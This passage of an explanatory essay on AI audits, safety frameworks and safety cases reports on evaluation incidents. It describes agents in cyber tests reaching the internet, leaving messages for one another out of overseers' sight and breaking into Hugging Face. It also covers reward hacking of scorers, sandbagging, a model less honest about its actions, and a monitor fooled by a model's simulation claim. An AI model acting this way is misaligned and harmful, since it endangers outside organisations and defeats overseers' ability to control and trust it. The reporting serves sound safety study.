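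3ie, which supported the evaluation, reports that the pollution control board responded by changing its regulations to make audits independent. A similar reform would be harder for AI because two competent auditors may disagree about how to measure whether a hiring tool is fair. The engineers in Gujarat could return to the same chimney with the same equipment and repeat the reading.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

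New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It prohibits employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the tool. The engineer's tool could fall under this law if an employer in the city relied heavily on its shortlists.

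The auditor has to calculate an *impact ratio*, which is the rate at which the tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most. If the tool shortlists 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, and does not require employers to stop using a tool that has a low ratio.

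An honest audit can therefore give a perfect score to an unfair tool. The engineer's tool in the earlier example selected men and women at the same rate, so its impact ratio would be 1, even though it overlooked many of the qualified women.

Audits of tools that score applicants can also miss differences among the top scorers, because the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, but 18 of the 20 highest scorers are men. The impact ratio is again 1, yet an employer who interviewed only the top 20 would see just two women.

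The law also leaves much of the method to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that auditors largely decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 16 auditors and other experts, who described great difficulty getting data from employers and from the vendors that build the tools. The law places duties only on the employer, although the vendor usually maintains the model. The interviewees also disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

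Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 published audits they could find up to November 2024. Of these, 83% were missing the race or sex of some applicants. At least one auditor had filled in applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

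Missing data can change the result a great deal. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.9, but the sex of another 40 applicants is unknown. The ratio would fall to 0.64 if those 40 were all women the tool rejected, and rise to 1.21 if they were all women it selected. Gerchick and colleagues made similar calculations for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.

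Some vendors and auditors nevertheless drew broad conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", though the public version did not say how many applicants were in each group. One auditor said that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most of the applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. News outlets had also described the law as requiring companies to prove that their software had no racial or gender bias. These statements show how people can overstate an audit's findings as they repeat them, but a vendor may exaggerate in public without believing what it writes.

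The audits did reveal some problems. Just over half included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, which readers could have seen in the figures but not from the word "passed" alone.

Published audits may also be an unrepresentative sample. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough for the law to apply. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit has no tool, considers its tool exempt, or would rather not publish the results. Nearly all the impact ratios in the reports the students found were above 0.8, and employers with worse results may have been less willing to publish them.

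The New York State Comptroller then checked the work of the city department that enforces the law. According to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper's summary of the Comptroller's report, the department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. If all 17 were genuine, the department had caught at most about 6% of them. Its reviewers had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

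The department depended on complaints to find other violations. But when state auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department. The small number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. The Comptroller's findings, as DLA Piper describes them, cover what the staff did and do not show whether anyone at the department was reassured by the low number.

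### Reviews of frontier safety frameworks

Outsiders could also check whether companies follow their own frontier safety frameworks, as Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. Anthropic and G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to such reviews.

The reviews are meant to reassure the company's own board, senior managers and staff on unrelated projects, among others. Homewood and colleagues point out that these people may have little idea whether their company is keeping its commitments. The engineer is in this position, and a competent reviewer could tell her something she has no practical way to find out. Staff may also follow the framework more carefully if they know that somebody will check.

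Homewood and colleagues warn, however, that a reviewer who wrongly finds a company compliant "creates a false sense of security within the company". They say this might happen because reviewers want to keep large clients, especially those that provide much of their income or also buy other services from them. Staff may also withhold information because they fear retaliation or expect nothing to change. But companies usually want reviewers with a good reputation, and a reviewer who became known for empty approvals could lose business.

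The reviewers may also lack the right skills. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms highly on experience of compliance reviews but low on knowledge of AI. Organisations that specialise in evaluating AI models are strong on knowledge of AI but weak on experience of compliance reviews. A joint team could cover both, though each organisation might assume the other had checked something that neither had.

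Two reviews with the same name can differ greatly. In the least demanding version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm would read documents such as organisation charts and public statements, and apply the framework as written. The company would announce that a review had taken place but not delay any release because of it. In the most demanding version, the accountants would work with experts in the field, examine internal records and technical systems, and test a detailed list of controls. The company would publish a summary and delay certain actions until it complied in the most important areas.

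If the engineer hears only that "an independent review took place", she cannot tell these two apart. Homewood and colleagues suggest that staff could read a lightly redacted report under a confidentiality agreement, which would let her see what the reviewers examined and found.

### Compliance and safety

A company can comply with its safety framework and still release a dangerous model, because the framework may omit a risk, set a threshold too high or require a safeguard that does not work. A company can also break its rules without making its model any more dangerous, for example by publishing a report a week late. Homewood and colleagues therefore distinguish a compliance review from an *adequacy review*, which examines whether the framework and how the company carries it out are good enough to control the risks.

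Most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored poorly, and some contain vague commitments. Homewood and colleagues quote a passage in which Anthropic says that it "may" seek outside experts' views before a final decision. The company complies with that passage whether or not it consults anyone, so a finding that it complied should not change anyone's confidence. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing such clauses with conditions that would oblige the company to act.

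Even a clear framework and a reliable reviewer may justify only a small increase in confidence that a model is safe. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 70% chance that her company follows its framework. She believes that a release has an 80% chance of being safe if it does, and a 60% chance if it does not. Her overall confidence in the release should be 74%:

0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.74

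A favourable review then makes her 95% sure that the company follows its framework. Her confidence that the release is safe should rise to 79%:

0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.79

She has learned a lot about compliance, but her confidence that the release is safe has risen by only five percentage points. Even if she were certain about compliance, that confidence could not exceed 80%. If she came away 95% sure that the release was safe, she would have confused compliance with safety, even though the reviewers had done their job perfectly.

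Greater confidence is justified only if someone examines whether following the framework makes a release safe. An adequacy review could do this for the company's rules as a whole, and an outside review of a safety case could do it for a particular model.

### Payment, access and rechecking in 2026

According to DLA Piper, New York's department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations on how it checks employers. It agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff, follow written procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools. A demonstration could reveal more than a posted summary, particularly about how recruiters use the scores. But employers would still choose and pay their auditors, and these commitments do not set a minimum impact ratio.

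New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including automated employment decision tools, affect employees. Such a study could examine results that impact ratios do not measure. But it is separate from the yearly audits and would not show whether the audit on an employer's website was accurate.

Some developers of frontier models have offered outsiders closer access. In September 2026, after a summer of security incidents involving AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to *embedded evaluators*, independent assessors who work inside it. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Until then, most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, so an evaluator who could see internal systems and question staff could have a much better chance of finding a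 fault.

Access alone would not have solved the problem in Gujarat, because the auditors could already visit the plants and measure chimney emissions. Many reported false figures because their clients were paying for a pass. If an AI company chooses, pays and can dismiss its embedded evaluators, they may face a milder version of the same pressure. Working beside the company's staff every day could add to it. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are more hopeful, since the same audit firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed.

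AI companies could copy the payment scheme fairly directly by contributing to a shared fund, which an outside body would use to pay the evaluators it appoints. Assigning a new team every year would be wasteful, because evaluators need time to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where the work is complex.

Rechecking would be harder to copy. The six practical questions that Homewood and colleagues discuss about compliance reviews include who should conduct them and what the company should disclose, but not who should recheck the reviewers. For a hiring tool, a second team could recalculate the impact ratios from the original records and ask recruiters to judge a sample of applications without seeing the tool's scores. For a dangerous capability, the second team could repeat some of the tests with its own methods, or plant faults to see whether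 the first team finds them. But if both teams trusted the same flawed test, they would reach the same wrong conclusion.

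## Safety assessments that reassure without testing

Accident investigators have repeatedly found flawed assessments that made a dangerous system seem safe, often in organisations that put great effort into safety. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) calls an assessment probatively blind if it gives people confidence in safety "disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems".

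### What makes an assessment blind

Engineers try to find out how safe a system is and to demonstrate its safety to people who did not take part in the work, such as managers and regulators. They often use the same test for both. Regulators typically assume that a test that can demonstrate safety would also have revealed danger. Rae and Alexander's term applies when that assumption is wrong.

Suppose an AI company gives its model access to customers' email, and the model sometimes sends a private file to the wrong person. Rae and Alexander would speak of probative blindness here only if the company ran a relevant test that people believed could reveal such mistakes, and managers' beliefs about safety did not change. Several similar failures would not qualify. If nobody tested for the fault, the company skipped an assessment. If a test revealed it and managers released the model anyway, they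 knew about the danger and failed to act. A privacy course for staff would not have found the fault, but nobody expected it to. A poor test of whether the model gives advice on weapons would be irrelevant to this failure.

That last condition makes the term narrower than unwarranted confidence. It excludes an engineer who goes from 80% to 98.7% sure after seeing the label "passed review", because her belief changed, though by too much. The decision-makers in Rae and Alexander's cases mostly expected good news from the start, and the assessments failed to make them doubt it. An unchanged belief is not always a mistake, because a good test of a sound system may leave a well-informed manager about as confident as before. After an accident, investigators know there was a danger to find. When there has been no accident, somebody has to ask what result the test would have given if the system had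 been dangerous, as Bayes' rule requires.

### Four accidents

In January 2013, lithium-ion batteries failed on two Boeing 787s, one parked in Boston and the other in flight. One cell had short-circuited and overheated, and the heat spread to the cells beside it. The manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had tested for this in 2006 by driving a steel nail through a cell. It concluded from the only documented test that the heat would not spread. But that test used a development version of the battery, was run below the maximum operating temperature, and did not fully match the set-up in the aircraft. The company also scanned every finished battery for defects, but the resolution was too low to show them.

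Thales then used GS Yuasa's figures in a risk analysis, Boeing used Thales's analysis, and the Federal Aviation Administration reviewed Boeing's analysis. None of the three found the mistake, and each approval gave the next reviewer another reason to expect the batteries to be safe.

In April 2010, a test on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig revealed a danger, but the crew misread the result. They were checking whether the cement at the bottom of a well would hold back oil and gas. They lowered the pressure in the drill pipe, and it should have stayed low if the cement was sound, but it rose. The crew attributed the rise to fluid pressing on the pipe from outside, an effect nobody had described before. They then measured the pressure in a smaller pipe, where it stayed low, and declared the test a success even though the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. The well blew out and 11 people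 died.

The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003 because a piece of foam insulation had damaged its wing during launch. Before the previous mission, a report had put the chance of losing foam from the same area at 1%. It left out several known losses on earlier flights and counted flights without a record as flights without a loss. Accident investigators later estimated the chance at 10%.

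During Columbia's last flight, engineers used a computer model to estimate the damage to the shuttle. The model predicted dangerous damage, but the engineers thought it overestimated the danger and judged, without much confidence, that the damage was acceptable. Their doubts became less clear as the result passed up to the managers, who took it as confirmation of what they already believed.

The fourth case is a 2009 Australian government programme that paid for home insulation. Industry representatives told officials that people had died in New Zealand while installing reflective foil. After several risk workshops with outside consultants, the officials produced a risk register that left out training and workplace safety. Four young installers died. The consultants later said that they had only run the process and relied on the department to identify the risks, while the department said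 it had hired them as the experts. The chain of reliance did not end with someone who had the evidence, as Hardwig's account requires.

### Conditions that invite false reassurance

Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that make probative blindness more likely, including a strong prior belief that the system is safe. The shuttle had flown 111 successful missions before Columbia's last flight, and the Deepwater Horizon crew celebrated seven years without a serious injury on the day of the blowout. A bad test result may be due to a fault in the system or in the test, and people who are sure of the system tend to blame the test.

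Another condition is that people come to call an assessment "successful" when it finds nothing. A related one is that managers or regulators want a clear, final answer. In all four cases, senior people who worried about safety asked for reassurance, and their organisations provided it. Assessors may also lack the necessary skill, or work too far from the people who design and run the system. The engineer who ran the computer model during Columbia's flight had used it only twice before, and doubted that it suited such a large piece of foam.

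Bad news is also less welcome when it is hard to act on. Officials in the insulation programme treated its start date as fixed, so they would have had no time to deal with a newly discovered danger. At NASA, engineers who called the foam dangerous would have contradicted a formal review that many of them had taken part in one mission earlier.

The remaining condition is that attention shifts from safety to compliance. Rae, Ben Hutchinson and Sidney Dekker later studied how written plans and safety audits can reassure people while hazards remain. Two of the earlier accidents show how this can happen. On Deepwater Horizon, staff followed a written decision tree for choosing tests and sent home a team standing by to check the cement by another method. The tree was too general to account for conditions at that well. In the insulation programme, auditors at first inspected less than 1% of installations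 and mostly examined paperwork for signs of fraud, so an official could have received a clean audit of a house where the installer had worked in danger.

The four cases show that expert organisations can run many assessments and still miss a fatal danger, but not how often this happens, because Rae and Alexander chose accidents whose investigators had already identified mistaken beliefs as important. They present their seven conditions as hypotheses and think that many organisations, perhaps most, work under them. If they are right, the conditions often exist without a disaster. They also assume that people acted reasonably on what they believed, so their study cannot distinguish sincere overconfidence from knowing negligence. They suggest studying ordinary work as well, for example by counting how often an assessment significantly changes a design.

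### The parts of a safety case

Anyone who writes a safety case has to write down why a test result should reassure people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that such cases have a history in safety-critical industries.

Barrett and colleagues (2025), who examined how much confidence such a case can justify, give the example of a company that makes the *claim* that it could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support this one. Part of the *evidence* is a successful drill of the company's emergency protocol. The *argument* is the reasoning for why success in a drill shows what would happen in a real attack. A *defeater* is a reason the argument might fail, such as a sign that staff would not follow the protocol in a real emergency.

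Barrett and colleagues use a method called Assurance 2.0, in which an unresolved doubt, or "defeater", leaves the claim it concerns unsupported. Every claim that depends on that one also loses its support, including the main claim. The company might still turn out to be fast enough, but its safety case no longer gives a reason to think so. Instead of resolving a small doubt, the safety case's writers can assess the risk it poses and explain why they accept it.

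Barrett and colleagues leave open whether answering a defeater (a reason to doubt a safety argument) should only restore people's earlier confidence or raise it. The answer probably depends on how the defeater was found. If a determined critic searched for weaknesses and found only one, which the company then fixed, the failure to find more is some evidence of safety. If the company itself thought of ten easy objections and answered them all, readers have learned very little, although the document may look more thorough.

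### Nimrod and confirmation bias

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft was old and engineers had modified it extensively. A safety case completed for the Nimrod shortly before the crash could have revealed such dangers.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people who produced the safety case started from the belief that the Nimrod was safe and saw the work as a chance to document the organisation's existing confidence. They left many of the hazards they listed open, so the document did not establish that those hazards were under control. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases". Rae and Alexander think this would have caused confusion, but they agree that an assessor trying to demonstrate safety will make different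 choices from one trying to investigate it.

Nancy Leveson, who also ran the experiment on separately written programs, objects more generally that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is (confirmation bias). A safety case may therefore make its authors more confident without making them better informed. She recommends that assessors try to show that the system is unsafe.

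Barrett and colleagues accept that authors will be biased, so they propose three rounds of criticism. The team first criticises its own argument, then other experts in the company attack it, and finally outsiders do. The researchers compare this to a trial, where the defence and the prosecution are both one-sided but their exchange usually leads to a sound verdict. They cite a case in which external reviewers of a missile defence system discovered a risk of accidental launch. One participant said the reviewers found it partly because they were not trying to confirm that the system was safe.

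This is a good answer to Leveson if the opponents are strong enough. A written argument gives them specific assumptions to attack, unlike the label "passed review". But a prosecutor can demand evidence and argues before an independent judge. A challenger inside an AI company may have a week to examine a case that took months to write, and the person judging the dispute may want to release the model.

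### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that such a model could cause severe harm inside the company only if it understood its own circumstances (situational awareness) and could act as stealthily as the most skilled humans. In DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show either ability.

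*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six outside experts examined this argument. They came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, the research organisation SaferAI and City St George's, University of London. The team used Assurance 2.0, which one member, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop. They followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

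The reviewers found little support for the assumption about stealth. It depended on the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, for which DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples". But its paper contained no formal threat model and no worked examples, only a short comparison with human employees. They pointed to two accidents in which ordinary controls had failed. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million.

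These examples are better evidence against DeepMind's broad claim than against its narrower argument about scheming, because nobody in either case was hiding anything. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm ($1 billion, about 100 deaths or thousands of casualties). CrowdStrike is the stronger example, and it shows that a company cannot assume ordinary oversight will prevent severe harm.

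DeepMind had also cited expert consensus that a model would need at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. The reviewers read the sources and concluded that they supported only the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. One of the cited papers also discussed alignment failures that do not require situational awareness.

Another assumption was that tests of the model would apply to the system employees use. The reviewers' own description of such a system had 11 parts, including tools, memory, monitoring and the people who review its work. DeepMind had tested only one of them, the language model. DeepMind also had not ruled out that the model had deliberately performed badly on the tests.

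The reviewers also judged how strongly the test results supported DeepMind's claims. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the relevant abilities on these tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in actual use. They decided against publishing numerical scores because the necessary judgements were too subjective and the tests overlapped.

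The review lists 20 defeaters, or weaknesses in the safety case, and notes that DeepMind's researchers had already identified ten of them. This is evidence against the idea that writing the case simply kept the researchers from seeing its weaknesses. However, they expected the case to hold for the near future without estimating the remaining risks or explaining why those risks were acceptable.

DeepMind's paper could leave readers more confident than its authors were. Its abstract described the model as "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming, but the main claim in its diagram was that the model "could not" cause severe harm, with no mention of scheming. An employee who saw only the diagram might think that DeepMind had also ruled out accidents and deliberate misuse. The paper did not define "severe harm" or make clear whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone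 or all of Google, which has 185,000 employees.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had published it only as research. If nobody relied on it for the decision, its flaws did not make that decision overconfident. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft of the findings. The review mainly produced recommendations, for example that developers should describe the whole system and say when a safety case expires. It did not lead to a revised safety case that others could compare with the first.

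The reviewers had their own bias, since they were looking for faults and judged what may have been a research paper by the standards for a high-risk release. They praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and said that the argument's gaps reflected the state of the field. Many of their concerns emerged on their first reading, and reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance noticed more of them, so an engineer without that experience might have found the same document convincing.

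The review also shows that better tests would not be enough. Companies in aviation and nuclear power have to provide evidence about their working practices as well as their products. A model may pass a test today and become dangerous after an update, so staff need to know that somebody will repeat the test. Procedures can provide evidence that this will happen, as long as nobody treats them as a substitute for testing.

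### Numerical confidence

A manager who reads a long safety case may want a single figure for how likely its main claim is to be true. Barrett and colleagues give a probability to each of the lowest-level claims, those that rest directly on evidence. They then combine these probabilities step by step to get one for the main claim.

In their example about taking a model offline, they assign the three smaller claims illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. The main claim needs all three to be true. If they are independent, and the reasoning that links them is certain, the company should be 43% confident in the main claim:

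0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.43

If the claims may not be independent, the authors can add up the doubts instead. Doubts of 40%, 10% and 20% total 70%, so confidence in the main claim is at least 30%, however the doubts are related. It is at most 60%, the confidence in the weakest claim.

The calculation can show where more work would help. If the company raised its confidence in the weakest claim from 60% to 90%, its overall confidence would rise from 43% to 65%. If it instead became certain of the claim that is already at 90%, its overall confidence would rise only to 48%.

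Small doubts also add up, as in the earlier seven-part fragment. If a case has 50 independent parts and all of them are necessary, 99.3% confidence in each part would justify only about 70% confidence overall. Separate arguments for the same claim could raise that figure, provided they do not share a mistaken assumption.

The result is only as accurate as the starting probabilities, which Barrett and colleagues found hard to obtain. They suggest using language models in place of the experts in the Delphi method, where several experts make estimates and revise them after considering one another's reasoning. Other people could repeat the procedure and read the reasoning, but repeating an estimate does not make it accurate, and language models often share the same errors. The problem is worse for new kinds of attack, since nobody can reliably estimate the risk from an attack they haven't imagined.

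A precise figure can also create false confidence. NASA's managers had one for the foam, and the shuttle investigators criticised safety reports for not giving a range. Barrett and colleagues think that producing the numbers can improve a safety case even when the numbers are doubtful. A company could get that benefit by showing its managers the weakest claims and a range of plausible values.

### Whether anyone understands the case

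People used to learn a lot about a system by writing a good safety case for it. A company can now have an AI model write much of the document, and may have little time to read it before a release. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that having a safety case may therefore no longer show that anyone understands the risks.

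They propose two additions. An *Understanding Basis* sets out whether the argument is consistent, how it connects to facts, which simplifications are close enough to the truth, and where it disagrees with outside sources. In a *Personal Understanding Statement*, the decision-maker claims to understand enough to decide, and must support that claim by explaining the case, reasoning from it, making predictions, challenging it and revising it when something changes. The decision-maker also records what she does not understand and whether it matters.

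Such a statement could expose a manager who is confident only because a safety case exists. If she cannot say which result would change her mind, she does not understand the argument well enough to rely on it. The researchers worked through the method for a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and found that it changed the decision, the system and the argument for its safety. However, they have not yet tried their tests of a decision-maker's understanding on anyone. Until somebody does, a signed statement could also reassure people without testing their understanding.

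### Safety cases before training

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that a model built for long tasks had failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. Actual use had served as an outcome check. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests, and later restored limited access. In August, it also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, while it gathered evidence about the model's behaviour and its safeguards.

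On 28 September OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier training run of this kind. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi was unsure that this would be enough but thought it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it.

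OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. It adds that the company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, so an employee who knows only this policy cannot tell whether the group examined a particular model.

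InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders then suggested a similar requirement for the whole industry. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set threshold of capability. OpenAI's leaders did not specify who would enforce this. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but outsiders cannot verify the perplexity figures OpenAI has published for its own models.

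OpenAI recently cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests found that it was less honest with users about its actions than the previous model and that it exceeded the limits of its tasks. Managers who only wanted reassurance could have blamed the tests instead. The cancellation is strong evidence that the tests could find a serious fault, but it does not show how many faults they miss in the models that OpenAI approves.

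The timing of a safety case may affect how honestly people write it. Once a training run has started, the company has spent heavily on it and each day of delay costs more, so the writers have a reason to explain away a bad result. They would have less room to do so if they had written down, before the run began, which results would stop it.

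## Test isolation that was assumed in 2026

Testing a model for dangerous abilities can cause harm. When companies measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, they switch off its usual safeguards to see the most it can do, and rely on isolation to protect everyone else. The model works in a *sandbox*, a computing environment that should have no open route to the internet or other systems.

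In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both discovered that their models had attacked real organisations during such tests. These incidents are the closest thing to a natural test of the overconfidence argument, because staff at both companies assumed the isolation worked and computer records later showed whether it did.

### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic's incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into another machine and retrieve hidden data. Irregular, a contractor that Meta and Google also used, had built the exercises. According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, neither of which knew about the connection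 until Anthropic found it in July.

Anthropic does not say which company was responsible for confirming that the connection was closed. If each thought the other had checked, they had the problem Homewood and colleagues foresaw in joint audits.

The statement about internet access was much like the engineer's "passed review" label. Staff gave it to the models as fact, although apparently nobody had checked it. For most of each run, the models' written reasoning treated real companies' systems as part of the exercise.

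Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests while they ran, but generally used automated tools to review a sample of the records afterwards. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In early April it had begun a company-wide effort to strengthen security, and moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. That effort overlooked evaluations, especially those in outside partners' environments. An employee who knew about the effort had good reason to become more confident in the company's security as a whole, but had learned nothing from it about Irregular's machines.

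OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its past tests. Staff began the search on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day. On 27 July they notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations. The two they managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so Anthropic might never have received a complaint from them.

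### What the late search found

The search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, about one in 23,500, a model gained unauthorised access to real systems. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, where the model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. In the remaining run, a model broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding in its reasoning that the target was real.

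Some of these records had existed since April, and staff found the incidents within two days of starting to look. They could therefore have checked outcomes months earlier, although OpenAI's disclosure had given them a much clearer idea of what to look for.

The check missed a set of runs, which staff found in August while gathering records for an outside investigation. One of these runs contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for at least six months. In a later assessment of all four incidents, Anthropic describes a much wider search of about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

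The wider search justifies more confidence than the first because it covered far more. But staff already knew about the four incidents, so finding them again is weak evidence of how many unknown ones the search would have caught. Anthropic also tested a new type of monitor on the malicious package incident. The monitor would have missed the attack because it accepted the model's written claim to be in a simulation, and a Claude model reviewing millions of records could make the same mistake.

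The later assessment also corrected Anthropic's July conclusions. The company had been somewhat encouraged by the model that stopped its attack. But when staff reran that model from different points in the record, it usually kept attacking, so its good behaviour may have been luck. Anthropic had also called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It now thinks that the models were reckless and reasoned selectively in favour of continuing, and that it should not have made such strong claims about their beliefs based only on their written reasoning.

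### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident involved ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could use a shared internal service to install software. OpenAI also intended most of them to work without communicating with each other. OpenAI's technical report on the incident and its blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) show that different groups of staff saw parts of the problem weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

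| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Began leaving messages for one another on the shared service | No recorded response |
| 26 May | Gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended | Around this time, one OpenAI team saw the messages and some forbidden internet use |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service | An alert led on-call staff to an ExploitGym test; they advised that it could continue |
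| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found the takeover, rebuilt the service and restarted cyber tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No recorded response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July |
| 19–21 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate, connect the two incidents and disclose them |

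Hugging Face knew that AI agents had carried out the intrusion but not which model powered them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The staff who made that inquiry evidently did not suspect their company's models. The inquiry is some of the best evidence of what anyone at OpenAI believed at the time, because the staff made it before they knew that one of those models was responsible.

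The agents returned to the internet on 8 July, and the alert came eleven days later, on 19 July. OpenAI monitored some models' written reasoning, but had concentrated on its employees' use of coding agents rather than on research tests. The alerts in June and July came from cybersecurity tools instead.

### What the outside investigators examined

OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate with help from a researcher at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents after the restart. About 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were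 looking for ways to trick the automated scorer.

The agents believed the scorer would check how they reached an answer. OpenAI's version did not, so it could have counted an answer obtained by cheating as a success, and anyone who saw only the scores might have mistaken cheating for skill.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices, read the agents' unredacted reasoning and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They had so much material that they relied on AI agents to analyse most of it, and those agents made errors.

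Their report is good independent evidence of what OpenAI's agents did between 7 and 13 July. It is much weaker evidence about the staff, because it did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how good OpenAI's own investigation was. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of what staff knew in May and June.

### Four explanations

Staff may have trusted the isolation too much, but there are other possible explanations for why the attacks happened and went unnoticed. More than one may be true.

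| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Misplaced confidence in a procedure | Staff were sure that the isolation worked, gave the set-up itself as their reason and had not tested it |
| Warnings overruled for speed | Someone with the power to stop the test understood the danger and continued to save time |
| Configuration error | Staff had checked the isolation sensibly, and a slip or a late change defeated the check |
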